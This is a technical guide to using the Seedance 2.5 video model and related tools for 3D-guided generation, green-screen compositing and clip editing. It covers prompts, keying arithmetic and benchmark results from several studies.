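Geometry can account for only part of that list. It determines where a shadow falls once the lamp's position is known. If a lamp at height H stands a horizontal distance D from a person of height h, the shadow on level ground has length hD/(H − h). The floodlight in the rooftop scene is 3.5 metres high and about 6.4 metres from Ines at the start, so her shadow would be about 6 metres long if the parapet did not interrupt it. It should fall towards the camera and to the left. The shapes don't determine the floodlight's colour or brightness, so those have to come from the prompt or an image.

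ByteDance Seed's own examples fit this division, since both take the look of the light from an image and neither names the white model as its source. Both white models could still have influenced the shadows. Seedance might work out the 3D layout and place shadows accordingly, or it might copy the shading that the 3D program put into the grey render. BytePlus presents copying as a feature, since a coarse white model can set the light's direction and the timing of its changes.

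To test whether Seedance uses the white model's geometry to cast shadows, a user can render the white model with flat light and no shadows, then generate the shot twice, with the floodlight on the left in one prompt and on the right in the other. If the shadows switch sides and are about the right length, Seedance has used the geometry. ByteDance Seed published no such comparison, so for now its claim is plausible but unsupported. A production that depends on an exact shadow should render that shadow in the 3D program and check whether Seedance keeps it.

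### A grey clip or a depth map

Some other video models accept stricter 3D guidance in the form of depth maps, which are greyscale images where each pixel's brightness represents its distance from the camera. A 3D program can export a depth map for every frame, which gives the video model the distance of each visible surface throughout the shot. Wan, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, accepts depth maps through an add-on called VACE.

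VACE feeds the depth video through a side network and adds the result to the main network's internal signals at the matching place and time. In simplified form, h′ = h + s × c, where h is the main network's signal, c is the signal from the depth map and s is the control strength. When s is zero, the depth map has no effect. As s rises, the output follows the map's outlines and distances more closely, but the model has less freedom to correct a crude shape.

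When a grey clip is used as a reference, the output matches it more loosely, because the model has to infer from the picture and the prompt which qualities to keep. A user can therefore ask for a cylinder's path without its shape, and the same clip can also supply cuts, light and sound. However, a match at any particular pixel isn't guaranteed, and the model can copy the grey surfaces along with the movement. ByteDance's prompts treat a white model as this kind of reference.

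A depth map contains no colours or materials to copy, and it cannot show lettering on a flat sign, the direction of the light or what an object is. It suits a fine white model better than a coarse one, because the depth map of a cylinder pushes the video model towards generating a cylindrical person. Zhu and colleagues set the strength at 0.5 in their tests with Wan, which presumably left some room for correction.

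### The proxy-video experiment

Zhu and colleagues tested both forms of guidance on tasks from VComBench, described in the previous section. Their grey animations, which they call proxy videos, work like coarse white models. A language model read each prompt and wrote a program that built and animated the scene in Blender. The language model then checked sample frames of the animation, with up to three attempts to get it right. MiniMax H3 received the animation as a reference video, and Wan received the depth map through VACE.

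The software made a proxy video only for requirements that the video model had handled poorly or inconsistently in earlier trials, such as a counted movement or a sequence of camera moves.

| | MiniMax H3 | Wan |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted requirements met with the original prompt | 7 of 17 (41.2%) | 20 of 53 (37.7%) |
| Targeted requirements met with a proxy video | 12 of 17 (70.6%) | 37 of 53 (69.8%) |
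| Whole tasks improved | 17 of 51 | 45 of 113 |
| Whole tasks tied | 21 | 43 |
| Whole tasks made worse | 13 | 25 |

The result for Wan is fairly convincing. Some of these requests also had reworded prompts, but rewording alone raised the success rate only to 45.3 per cent, so most of the gain came from the visual guidance. The H3 result is based on five additional successes out of 17. Its true success rate could plausibly be about 47 to 87 per cent with proxy videos and 22 to 64 per cent without them.

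The results for whole tasks are less impressive. To count as an improvement, a clip had to beat the clips made from both the original prompt and the reworded one. About a quarter of the H3 tasks and a fifth of the Wan tasks got worse, presumably because the guidance helped with the movement it targeted but disturbed something else. There are also more tasks than targeted requirements, although each proxy video should have had at least one target, so the percentages in the first two rows may cover only some of the tasks.

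In one task, a floor lamp had to turn once on the spot while the camera moved 6 metres to the left without panning. With the original prompt, H3 met one of the three requirements and Wan met none. With a reworded prompt, each met one. When given a proxy video, both met all three, but they also copied small props from the grey scene that nobody had asked for, and the H3 clip no longer looked like real footage.

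The props may have come from one of the researchers' rules, which let the software add three to six plain boxes to make camera moves visible. In the same set of rules, the researchers warned that the video model copies whatever the scene contains. It is better to use objects that belong in the shot, such as the parapet and water tank on the roof.

In another task, Wan had to generate a low-angle shot of a fire hydrant in which the camera moves closer while a long message appears on a sign. Depth guidance and rewording raised the number of requirements met from two to five out of six. The camerawork was right and the message appeared on time, but it was not fully legible, and a depth map cannot carry that kind of detail.

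### Tests with Seedance 2.5

The experiment did not test proxy videos on Seedance 2.5 because Zhu and colleagues ran the model through an interface that they say offered neither proxy-video nor depth control. The improvement from about 40 to 70 per cent was measured only on H3 and Wan, so it should not be quoted for Seedance.

In *RenderBench*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave 3D renders to Seedance 2.5. They filmed 12 real scenes, mostly with moving cameras or people, and built a matching 3D version of each. They gave the video models a simple render of the 3D scene and photographs of the real place, then compared the output with the real footage, which the models had not seen.

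| Compared with the real footage | Render given to the models | Wan with VACE | MiniMax H3 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour difference (lower is better) | 10.82 | 5.52 | 4.61 | 2.79 |
| Matching edges (higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Depth error (lower is better) | 0.217 | 0.157 | 0.114 | 0.133 |
| Overlap of object outlines (higher is better) | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
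| Tracking error (lower is better) | 0.0089 | 0.0090 | 0.0068 | 0.0073 |

Seedance came closest to the real colours and edges, while H3 was slightly better on depth, outlines and movement. With only 12 scenes, the small gaps between them could easily be due to chance. Both did clearly better than Wan, even though Wan has stricter control. The models differ in many other ways, so the results aren't a fair comparison of depth maps and references, and Qiu and colleagues warn against ranking all the models together.

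The scores also do not measure how closely a model followed its guide. The 3D scenes were imperfect copies of the real ones, so a model that corrected a mistake in the render would score better than one that reproduced it. The renders also had materials and lighting, which made them a more detailed guide than a plain white model. Still, the edge score of 0.48 suggests that generated edges may not line up exactly with a 3D scene, so an artist who plans to combine a Seedance clip with other layers from the same scene should test the alignment early.

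Two other papers include examples of grey renders used this way. Chang and colleagues changed a character's path in one rebuilt scene and the viewpoint in another, then used the new renders to guide Seedance 2.5. Their benchmark scores cover the 3D scenes, not the finished videos. FilmFlow pairs each of two grey renders with four prompts, using an unspecified version of Seedance. In the resulting videos, people, animals, robots and fantasy creatures appear in the same places at the same times. The examples show that one white model can serve several visual styles, but a few selected clips are not enough to establish how often this works.

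The evidence suggests that Seedance 2.5 can follow a 3D guide about as well as H3 does. It is reasonable to hope that Seedance would show a gain like H3's, but nobody has measured this with plain grey models.

### Stiff limbs, misread shapes and grey surfaces

When a character holds their arms rigidly at their sides or glides across the floor without taking proper steps, the problem often starts in the white model. If a figure has arms but the animator has not moved them, Seedance may reproduce the motionless arms. BytePlus recommends adding arms, wings and similar parts only when their animation is complete. The animator can finish the animation or delete the parts, then describe the gesture in the prompt. The figure's speed should also match the prompt. A person who covers 3 metres in three seconds is strolling, but covering the same distance in one second requires a run, so a prompt that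 asks for a walk would contradict the white model.

Seedance can also misread a shape. It might turn the water tank into a third person, or the parapet into a bench. This is most likely when two objects have similar shapes and the prompt mentions only one of them. The fix is to make the shapes clearly different, name each one in the prompt and delete any that aren't named. A shape that stands in for an unusual creature should also have roughly that creature's build. Runware found that movement transfers most reliably between similar bodies, because when the bodies differ, the model has to invent the movement, such as how a four-legged animal would perform a human dance.

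Sometimes grey material shows through in the finished clip, so walls look like clay, skin has a plastic sheen, or the background stays blank. This is easiest to spot in areas that no image covers, such as the floor or the far side of a building. The prompt should exclude the grey surfaces and empty background and name the final materials and style, but a written exclusion may not be enough. Zhu and colleagues told H3 to use the grey animation only as a guide to movement, and the lamp clip still contained props copied from the animation. H3 had no image of the finished lamp or room in that test. Attaching a picture of the setting as well as the characters gives the model something to replace the grey with.

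## Placing green-screen footage in a generated scene

A white model shows where Ines stands and when Daniel reaches for her, but the cylinders representing them can't show facial expressions. If two actors have already played the rooftop scene in front of a green screen, the footage also contains their expressions, gestures and voices. Seedance 2.5 can generate the roof and the city around them. Compositing software can also place the actors in that setting, but it works very differently, which affects how much of their performance is preserved.

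### One pixel at the edge of the hair

The compositing equation, C = αF + (1 − α)B, mixes the actor's colour F with the background's colour B according to the opacity α. *VideoMaMa* (2026), a paper on extracting mattes with a video model, applies the same equation to the original footage, where B is the green screen and C is the colour the camera recorded. Keying reverses the mixing to recover F and α from C.

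Suppose a wisp of Ines's brown hair covers 40 per cent of a pixel. On a scale from 0 to 100, the hair's red, green and blue values are 30, 20 and 15, and the screen's are 10, 70 and 20. The camera records:

- Red: 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 10 = 18
- Green: 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × 70 = 50
- Blue: 0.4 × 15 + 0.6 × 20 = 18

Even if the software knows the screen's colour, it has to work out four unknowns (α and the hair's three colour values) from three recorded values. Olive hair with values of 26, 30 and 16 that covered half the pixel would produce the same recorded values, so every keyer has to make some assumption.

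Foundry's *Keylight* is a colour-difference keyer, which relies on how far green exceeds the other colours. A simple version of the method subtracts the larger of red and blue from green, which gives 32 for the mixed pixel and 50 for the bare screen. The screen's share of the mixed pixel is then 32/50, or 64 per cent, so the estimated α is 0.36, compared with a true value of 0.4.

Over a night sky with values of 5, 10 and 20, the correct α and F give a pixel of 15, 14 and 18. If the artist has the right α but uses the recorded colour as F, the result is 10, 26 and 19. The green value is nearly twice what it should be, and a row of such pixels puts a green outline around Ines's head.

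Green spill causes a similar tint further in, because the screen reflects green light onto skin and clothes. This makes F too green even where α is 1. In Keylight, the artist reduces spill by picking a skin tone from the footage. Motion blur also mixes colours. If Daniel's hand covers a pixel for a quarter of the time the shutter is open, α is 0.25. A mask that allows only 0 or 1 would give the blurred hand a hard edge.

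### What happens when Seedance redraws the actor

Where α is 1, the equation reduces to C = F. An artist may adjust the colours afterwards, but the eyes, mouth and fingers are still the ones the camera recorded. Seedance instead redraws the whole frame, including the actors, so any pixel in Ines's face can change.

BytePlus warns in *How To Use Seedance 2.5* that an edit may not match its source video frame by frame and that its length may differ by up to about 0.3 seconds. At 24 frames per second, that is about seven frames, enough to put a spoken "b" out of sync with the closing of the lips. Runware's *Editing video* says that a relit café shot "kept every pixel of the performance". Runware presumably means that the woman's movements look the same, since the change in the light on her must have changed the pixels.

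Seedance does not appear to return a matte or a separate layer for the actors. Neither ByteDance Seed's launch post nor the BytePlus guide mentions one. Cloudflare's example response contains a single video file, and Runware lists MP4 and MOV as the output formats. Some MOV files carry an alpha channel, but Cloudflare recommends the format only for its colour fidelity. A production should therefore plan for a single flattened video.

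Revisions are harder with Seedance than with separate layers. If the director likes the actors but wants a smaller water tank, an artist with layers can change the background and leave the actors alone. With Seedance, the change requires another edit, which may alter the actors too. Reusing the random seed, the number that normally fixes the starting noise, may not help. Cloudflare warns that the same seed does not guarantee the same result.

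Matting software could try to cut the actors out of the finished clip, but *Alpha as an Efficiency Signal* (2026) points out that a finished picture does not uniquely determine the foreground colour and α, so the extracted layer may still contain traces of the generated background. Prompting Seedance for a black-and-white matte video would probably also work badly. According to *TokenMatte* (2026), the encoders in video models are designed for natural colour pictures and lose very fine hair and soft edges when they compress a matte.

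A safer way to keep the layers is to key the original footage and have Seedance generate only the empty roof. The actors then remain as filmed, but the crew has to match the camera, perspective and light. A white model of the roof can help with the camera and perspective.

### Keeping the performer or only the movement

Green-screen footage can be the source video for an edit that keeps the performer and changes the surroundings. It can also be a motion reference, in which case Seedance copies the movement and generates a new character.

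The feature names don't reliably show whether Seedance will keep the footage or regenerate it. 张, in *字节跳动发布Seedance 2.5，单次生成翻倍至30秒，AIGC落地加速*, mentions both green-screen "reference" and green-screen "editing", but describes the reference feature as keeping the subject unchanged. The wording of the prompt matters more. Runware reports that verbs such as "edit", "replace" and "relight" lead Seedance to keep the source video, whereas a reference video leads it to regenerate the shot around the movement. Runware's service also has a setting that forces Seedance to treat the request as an edit.

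For an edit, BytePlus recommends naming the footage as the only source for the performance, limiting the change to the area outside the performers' silhouettes and listing what must stay. Adapted to the rooftop scene, with the photograph of the roof as @Image 1, the prompt could be:

> Edit @Video 1. It is the only source for the two performers, their actions, dialogue, camera movement and timing.
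>
> Replace only the green background outside their silhouettes with the roof in @Image 1, at night. Take the layout, brick parapet and water tank. Ignore the daylight and the two workers.
>
> Keep the performers' faces, hairstyles, clothes, expressions, positions, sizes, gestures and lip movements.
>
> Change the performers only by adding light from a floodlight on the right and slight movement of loose hair and coat hems in the wind.
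>
> Keep the dialogue unchanged. Add light wind and distant traffic.

BytePlus's background template forbids changes to the subject and doesn't include the list of permitted changes. That list follows another BytePlus example, in which a wall changes colour and the person's skin tone may change in response to the new light. Runware's prompt for moving a presenter into an office also includes a request to relight her edges so that she doesn't look pasted onto the room.

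For a motion reference, suppose a stunt performer in a tracksuit has filmed Ines's step back towards the parapet. The request includes the portrait of Ines as @Image 1 and the photograph of the roof as @Image 2:

> @Video 1 gives only the woman's movements, her path and the timing. Ignore her face, hair, body, clothes and the green background. The woman in @Video 1 corresponds to Ines. @Image 1 gives Ines's face, hair and yellow raincoat. Ignore the studio. @Image 2 gives the roof, parapet and water tank. Ignore the daylight and the two workers. Ines performs the movements from @Video 1 on the roof at night. Use a photorealistic film style, with floodlight from the right.

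An edit is the right choice when the director has approved a take and wants that actor's performance on screen. A motion reference suits footage that only demonstrates an action, such as a dance, a fight move or a hand turning a product. According to Dreamina's *Seedance 2.5 Green Screen Reference AI Video Generator*, such footage does not need to look cinematic as long as the action is clear.

CapCut's *Seedance 2.5 Prompt Guide for Advertisers* includes a prompt that falls between the two, replacing the person in a video with someone from a photograph. This edits existing footage but generates a new face, so it doesn't suit shots where the original actor's expressions matter. Footage that shows a real actor's face may also run into the service's upload limits, which a later section covers.

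### From a training clip to a match

ByteDance Seed's example of green-screen editing turns one clip of a footballer in training into three scenes in 15 seconds.

| Seconds | Instructions in the prompt | What Seedance has to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Outdoor training. Rocks, bricks, tyres and wooden crates replace the obstacles. | Daylight, ground under the player's feet, and new objects that fit the player's path |
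| 4–10 | A locker room where friends encourage the player. | Indoor light, and people who look at the player and react |
| 10–15 | An international match. Defenders and a goalkeeper replace the training poles, and the player scores. | A stadium, opponents who respond to the player, and a ball that gets past the goalkeeper |

The prompt also includes the player's wardrobe among the things to generate, so the video doesn't have to keep the filmed clothes. BytePlus recommends listing what to keep, but the prompt has no such list, even for the player's face or footwork. ByteDance Seed presents the example as editing but labels the prompt reference-to-video. It falls somewhere between the two, because the player and the basic movement come from the footage and nearly everything else is new.

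An artist with ordinary compositing software could put the player in three locations. It would take more work to paint out the training obstacles, film or animate the other players and fit new clothes to a moving body, so Seedance could save a great deal of labour there.

The last five seconds are the hardest. The player timed each swerve around a stationary training pole. A defender who stood that still would look wrong, but the player can't react to one who lunges, because the player's movements are already on film. This part combines both of the model's acknowledged weaknesses, complex motion and interaction between subjects.

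A production team could cut the footage at 4 and 10 seconds and edit the three parts separately. The cuts would then fall on exact frames, and the team could redo a bad goal scene without losing a good locker-room scene. But the player's appearance might change between parts, so all three requests should use the same reference images for the face and any clothes that appear more than once.

### Acceptable changes and spoiled takes

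ByteDance Seed promises that Seedance 2.5 will keep the main subject "intact" while adapting clothes, hair, gait and light to the new setting. It can't fully do both, because changing the rhythm of a person's walk slightly changes their performance.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *FreeCHROMA* that by this stage of a film production, the director has usually approved the actor's identity, expression, movement and costume, so the software should change only what it must to make the actor fit the scene. By that standard, some of the changes ByteDance Seed advertises are much safer than others.

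| | Usually acceptable | Likely to spoil the take |
|---|---|---|
| Light | New direction, colour and shadows | A different face shape or age, or missing skin detail |
| Clothes | Hems and sleeves that move in the wind | A new cut, collar or logo that doesn't match the next shot |
| Hair | Loose strands that move | A new length or parting, or hair across the eyes |
| Walk | Small corrections where a foot meets uneven ground | A lost limp or hesitation, or a late arrival at a mark |
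| Face and speech | New light only | A changed smile, blink, glance or pause |

The walk is the riskiest item ByteDance Seed mentions because so much else depends on it. Suppose an actor takes 12 frames per step and Seedance stretches each step to 15, perhaps because the new ground is snow. After eight steps the actor is 24 frames late, which is one second at 24 frames per second. An edit keeps roughly the original length, so Seedance would have to make up the time elsewhere, perhaps by cutting the pause before the next line.

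If the ground in the generated scene would change how the actor walks, it is better to film them on a similar surface, such as sand, a slope or a soft mat. A fan can move the actor's hair and coat if the scene is windy. The prompt can then limit Seedance to changing the background and lighting, which makes it less likely to redraw the actor's body.

### Preparing the shoot

Dreamina's *Green Screen vs Seedance 2.5* (2026) gives the usual advice for green-screen work, including a smooth screen, even light on the screen and the subject, and no clothes close to the screen's colour. Runware adds that noisy or shaky footage makes backgrounds harder to separate. It also reports that an edit works with any plain backdrop. Green is still the better choice for an important take, because the crew can key the footage in the ordinary way if Seedance changes the performance.

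Several other precautions are worth the time on set:

- Place the actors a few metres in front of the screen. This reduces spill and keeps their shadows off it.
- Build whatever they touch. A plain block at the height of the parapet gives Ines's hand something solid to rest on.
- Mark what they look at. If a generated person will stand on the left, put a piece of tape at that person's eye level.
- Film the feet if the finished shot will show them, with a few marks on the floor to make sliding easier to spot later.
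- Keep the take short. BytePlus recommends a source video of less than 20 seconds and one to five reference images.
- Keep the original sound recording, so that an editor can restore the dialogue if Seedance alters it.

If the crew knows the final setting, it should light the actors for that setting, which also helps with an ordinary composite. If the same take has to fit several settings, soft light is probably safer, because strong studio shadows would be wrong in most of them and Seedance would have to remove the shadows.

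### Checking the result

Dreamina's *Turn Green Screen Clips into Film Scenes* tells users to check that the original performances remain accurate. You need the source video beside the result to do this properly. You can line up the two clips at a precise moment near the start, such as when Daniel's fingers touch Ines's sleeve, then check whether a moment near the end also lines up. If it doesn't, the timing has drifted within the shot.

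Watch once at normal speed for the acting, then step through the frames:

1. **Face.** Compare the eyelids, the corners of the mouth and any moles or scars. Blinks should start on the same frame. Pay most attention to the strongest expression in the shot, because a small change there can alter its meaning.
2. **Hands.** Count the fingers before and after every fast movement. Check that a hand closes around an object and doesn't pass through it.
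3. **Feet.** Pick a crack or stain on the generated floor. While a foot bears weight, it should stay fixed beside that point, and its shadow should touch the sole.
4. **Edges.** Enlarge the hair, the sleeves and the gap between arm and body. Look for green tints, pale outlines and strands that appear and vanish.
5. **Eyeline.** Draw a line from the eyes towards whatever the actor is supposed to see. In the football example, the player's glance should land on a defender and not on the space where a pole used to be.
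6. **Lip sync.** Find the sounds "p", "b" and "m", which close the lips, and check that the lips meet on the right frame. Do this against the original recording as well as the generated sound.

Clothes need to be checked separately through the whole clip. In one test in Kapwing's *Is Seedance 2.5 Actually Better Than 2.0?*, a generated woman's studded leather jacket gradually turned into something like a bomber jacket. In another, a woman ran in apparent slow motion while the people around her moved at normal speed. Neither test used green-screen footage, but both faults would be serious in a shot that places a real performer among generated people.

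### A neural keyer keeps the original actor

Artists can use AI to key difficult edges without having it redraw the performance. CorridorKey, an open-source neural keyer from Corridor Digital, separates the mixed colours at the subject's edge. Its creator explains in LateNite's *Frequently Asked Questions* that traditional keyers struggle with these pixels and that many AI tools output a hard mask, which destroys partly transparent detail. No Film School's *Will This Open-Source AI Tool Change How VFX Keying Is Done?* reports that CorridorKey reconstructs the foreground colour as well as the matte. For the wisp of hair, a perfect result would be an α of 0.4 and the original brown of 30, 20 and 15.

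Digital Production's *Beeble adds CorridorKey green screen model* (2026) reports that the online service Beeble added CorridorKey in April, alongside MatAnyone, another matting model. Beeble's *CorridorKey* page describes the output as a 10-bit MOV with the foreground colour and an embedded alpha channel, at up to 2K and 60 frames per second. An artist can put that layer over any background without changing the actor. Beeble also advertises "zero spill", which is worth checking on blond hair and white clothes.

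Keying is the safer method for a close-up with dialogue, because Seedance can change the actor's face. A keyer won't generate a city, move a coat in the wind or cast a shadow on a roof, but those are usually smaller problems in a close-up. Seedance is more useful in a wide action shot, where the face is small and the actor's contact with the surroundings matters more. Even Dreamina, which sells access to Seedance, recommends a conventional green screen for accurate and repeatable compositing.

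### What relighting research has measured

Researchers have built models that change the light on a filmed person while trying to preserve everything else. None of the tests below includes Seedance, but they give some idea of how difficult this is.

*HarmoVid* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) relights a person to match a new background. The paper calls unwanted changes to the person or the background "identity shift". In its study, 33 people compared five methods and marked every result they considered appropriate. For preserving the person's identity and appearance, they approved HarmoVid's results 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for the four earlier methods.

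*FlashRelight* (Sheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) first removes the original light from a portrait video and then adds the new light, which can change from moment to moment. The researchers argue that a model that does both at once has to infer which shadows belong to the old light. FlashRelight scored 0.81 for identity similarity, while three earlier methods scored between 0.52 and 0.61. However, the researchers made the test videos from still photographs of 10 people under changing light. The faces did not move, so the score doesn't measure whether the method preserves expressions and eye movements.

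Wu and colleagues' FreeCHROMA is the closest of these models to Seedance's green-screen editing. The user supplies the cut-out performer, a mask and one to three pictures of a place. The pictures do not have to match the camera angle of the footage. The model generates the surroundings and adjusts the light on the performer in one process.

The model's training shows why keeping a person intact can conflict with making them respond to a new scene's light. Wu and colleagues cut people out of ordinary videos, altered the light on them and trained the model to restore the original video. Without the altered light, the model could succeed by copying the person exactly. A version trained without this step tended to keep the old light in new scenes, and its score for matching light fell from 7.96 to 6.96, apparently out of 10.

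Wu and colleagues compared eight methods on 1,000 combinations of performer and background, using a vision-language model to score the results. FreeCHROMA scored 9.90 for preserving the performer, 8.17 for edges and 7.96 for light. Six of the eight methods scored above 9 for preservation, but none scored above 8.2 for edges or 8 for light. These scores suggest that edges and light are now harder to get right than preserving the performer, but that depends on the scoring model having detected small changes in expression, which is far from certain.

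A more cautious approach adjusts the photographed pixels instead of generating new ones. *Geometry-Driven Shadow Harmonisation for Composited Faces* (2026) multiplies them by a smoothly varying factor within fixed limits. If the limits were 0.8 and 1.2, for example, a pixel with a brightness of 50 would end up between 40 and 60, so a scar would stay where it was. The paper notes that methods with richer lighting effects regenerate the skin and don't limit how much identity or texture can change. Seedance's published material gives no such limit either.

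No independent test of Seedance 2.5 on green-screen footage seems to have been published. Dreamina's page on green-screen references quotes satisfied users, but their comments are dated 10 to 17 June, before ByteDance had previewed the model. A production that wants to rely on the feature should film a short test with a close-up, a hand movement and a few steps, then run the same edit several times. Five good results out of five would be encouraging, but the true success rate could still plausibly be as low as about 50 per cent.

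## Changing the picture or sound of an existing clip

Suppose the director approves the rooftop scene but wants the violin case to be black instead of red. Generating the shot again from a new prompt would also change the performance. To edit the shot instead, the director gives Seedance the approved clip and describes only what should change. The clip can be camera footage or a video that Seedance generated. Seedance still redraws the whole frame, so the parts the director liked can change too.

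### Writing the request

BytePlus, in *How To Use Seedance 2.5*, builds an editing prompt from five parts:

1. The goal, which states what to add, remove, replace or adjust, and whether this applies to the whole video or a range of seconds.
2. The source video, named as the only source for the people, setting, actions, camera, sound and order of events.
3. The role of each reference, such as a photograph that gives only the shape and material of a new object.
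4. The scope, meaning the object, area, seconds or type of sound that may change.
5. Everything that must stay the same.

These parts overlap considerably, but the repetition is useful. Runware reports that the model tends to change more than the user wanted when the prompt doesn't specify what should stay the same.

For every edit, as for green-screen takes, the recommended limits are a source video under 20 seconds and one to five reference images. According to BytePlus, six to eight images may also work, but less reliably. The edited clip takes its aspect ratio and approximate length from the source, and the user can't set either. On Runware, the safest settings are "edit" for the operation and "auto" for the duration. If the user lets the prompt determine the operation and enters a length in seconds, Runware accepts the request, but generation fails.

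Dreamina also has an Intelligent Edit Mode. According to a promotional article on the Indonesian news site Tirto, the user picks a moment, marks an area of the picture and gives an instruction or a reference image. Marking an area should help when words alone would be ambiguous, for instance when the user wants to change only one of six identical windows.

### Replacing or removing an object

Adapted from BytePlus's template, the prompt for the violin case could be:

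> Edit @Video 1. Replace only the red violin case with the black case in @Image 1.
>
> @Video 1 is the only source for the performers, roof, actions, camera movement, sound and order of events.
>
> @Image 1 gives only the black case's shape, leather and locks. Ignore its background.
>
> There is exactly one violin case throughout. The black case appears, moves, passes behind people and leaves the frame exactly when the red case did.
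>
> Keep the performers, their hands, the parapet and everything else unchanged.

Stating the number of cases makes it less likely that both the old and new cases appear. The sentence about timing matters when something hides the object. If Ines's raincoat covers the case for a second, the case should still be black when it reappears.

Errors are most likely where the object touches something. If the new case has a thicker handle, Seedance has to redraw Ines's fingers around it. A replacement of about the same size and shape avoids this. Lettering is also risky, and BytePlus recommends waiting until post-production to add signs, product specifications and other text that must be exact.

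A prompt that removes an object should also describe what belongs behind it. Runware's example removes a delivery scooter from in front of a bakery and fills the gap with cobblestones and a kerb. The scooter's shadow on the ground or its reflection in the bakery window can remain after it has gone, so it helps to check for both. If the camera moves, the new cobblestones should move with the rest of the street rather than slide across it.

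### Changing the background or the light

The prompt pattern for green-screen footage also applies to replacing an ordinary background. In BytePlus's template, the reference image can supply the depth of field and the direction of light as well as the layout. The boundary between performer and background is often less clear in ordinary footage than in green-screen footage. If a presenter leans on a desk, Seedance could treat the desk as part of the old room and replace it, so the prompt should name everything the performer touches as something to keep.

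A relighting prompt should describe both the old light and the new. Runware found that "from a cool overcast afternoon to a warm amber dusk" works better than "make it warmer". A change meant for one part of the picture can spread, so a light added to one wall may warm the whole room. The shadows may also keep their old direction when the colours change.

If the picture only needs to be warmer overall, colour correction in an ordinary editing program is safer, because it leaves every face as it was. Relighting with Seedance makes more sense when the shadows have to move.

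### Changing a few seconds

Runware added lightning to a storm with an instruction that applied only "between 0:02 and 0:04". The prompt also described the dim blue-grey light that should return afterwards. Without that description, the change is more likely to continue past the end of the range. It can also start too early.

In its prompt, Runware asks Seedance to leave the rest of the clip exactly as it was. An editor doesn't have to rely on this and can use the new version for only those two seconds, with the original footage before and after. 爱范儿's *Seedance 2.5 之后，AI 视频进入 Harness 时代* (2026) describes a similar workflow in LibTV, a platform built around the model. The user selects the unsatisfactory part, describes it again and puts the new piece back into the full video.

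爱范儿 recommends this for shots that are fairly independent. In the middle of a continuous shot, the join may show because a cloud or a strand of hair suddenly changes position. The join is easier to hide at an existing cut, during a fast movement or, in the storm clip, during the lightning flash.

### Timestamps are not frame numbers

BytePlus states that timestamps allocate time to events and "are not frame-accurate edit points". *字节跳动Seedance 2.5单次30秒+50路参考，AI视频“时长短、不可控、难修改”的局限真被打破了？* (购机指南局, 2026) is therefore wrong to list frame-level precision among the new editing features. Runware recommends time ranges accurate to about one second, and 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* puts the precision of timestamps at within one second. Kittl, a design platform that offers the model, gives the output rate as 24 frames per second, so a timestamp can be off by up to 24 frames, while film editors often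 move a cut by one or two.

Editing can change the clip's length by up to about 0.3 seconds, or seven frames, as with green-screen edits. BytePlus attributes this mainly to how the model handles frames at transitions.

A seven-frame difference in length matters when an edited clip goes back into a finished sequence, though nobody would notice it in a clip that stands alone. Suppose the original shot lasts 240 frames. If the edited version has 247 and the editor inserts all of them, every later shot starts seven frames late against the music. Five such shots could add up to a delay of 1.5 seconds. If the edited version has only 233 frames, it leaves a seven-frame gap.

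Trimming the clip to 240 frames fixes its length but not necessarily its timing. The editor should compare the same events in both versions near the start, middle and end of the shot. For a clip that has come back too long, the results might look like this:

| Delay at start, middle and end | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4 and 4 frames | Extra frames at the beginning | Move the clip four frames earlier |
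| 0, 7 and 7 frames | Extra frames at a point in the first half | Find that point and remove them |
| 0, 3 and 7 frames | The whole clip runs slightly slow | Speed it up by about 3 per cent |

It also helps to send Seedance a little more footage than the sequence needs. An extra half-second at each end gives the editor 12 spare frames per end to absorb the difference. If the film runs at 25 or 30 frames per second, the editing program has to repeat, drop or blend some frames, so they won't correspond one to one even when the length is right.

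### Changing only the camera

ByteDance Seed published an edit of a 15-second breakfast scene that keeps the people, their actions and the visual style but replaces the camera movement. The right-hand column below gives examples of what the original camera may not have recorded.

| Seconds | New camera movement | What Seedance may have to invent |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Skims past the pan like a tiny drone, follows the popping toast, then whips across to the coffee | Fine detail on the pan and toast |
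| 4–7 | Moves in and along the rim of the pan as the egg flips | The far side of the pan and the underside of the egg |
| 7–11 | Rises to look straight down, then descends across the plate and keys | The tops of objects and the table behind them |
| 11–15 | Follows the hands in close-up, moves in on the food, then pulls back to show both people | Parts of the room outside the original frame |

A small camera movement can reveal a large area of background. Suppose a coffee mug 10 centimetres wide stands half a metre from the camera, with a wall behind it 2 metres from the camera. The wall is four times as far away as the mug, so the mug hides a strip of wall 40 centimetres wide. When the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the hidden strip moves by b × (2/0.5 − 1), or 3b, in the opposite direction. Moving the camera 14 centimetres therefore shifts the strip by 42 centimetres, which reveals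 all of the wall that was originally hidden. If the camera and the mug both stayed still in the source clip, none of its frames shows that part of the wall.

If the camera moves closer and the pan grows from 200 pixels wide in the source to 1,280 in the new shot, the pan covers about 41 times as many pixels. Seedance has to make up most of the scratches, reflections and drops of oil. These may look believable, but the source footage isn't detailed enough to confirm them. If the hidden side of an object matters, such as the back of a product, it is safer to film it or supply a photograph.

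The actions keep their original timing, so the new camera has to be in the right place when they happen. In the breakfast scene, the toast should pop during the first 4 seconds and the egg should flip between seconds 4 and 7. It helps to note the time of every important action in the source video before writing a similar prompt.

Some camera changes don't need Seedance. An editor can crop 4K footage to half its width and height and still have a full 1080p picture, which allows a slow zoom or a small pan without generating any new imagery.

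Cong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniXRef*, measured how accurately several models could give an existing video a new camera path. The researchers, from Brown University and Adobe, supplied the path as a second video. They then estimated the camera's position and rotation in 32 frames of that video and of the output. Averaged over the 31 frames after the first, the errors were:

| | Rotation error | Position error |
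|---|---|---|
| OmniXRef (the researchers' own model) | 1.6° | 0.13 |
| CamCloneMaster | 3.9° | 0.30 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 8.2° | 0.72 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 8.1° | 0.72 |

The position scale sets each path's farthest distance from its start to 1. A camera moving steadily in a straight line at right angles to the correct path would have an average error of about 0.73, so Seedance's result is very poor, and 2.5 is no better than 2.0. A camera that hardly moved could also score this badly, because the scaling enlarges small wobbles. The test used paths from videos, so written plans like the one for breakfast might work better. Until someone measures that, this kind of edit is a poor choice for shots that need an exact new camera path.

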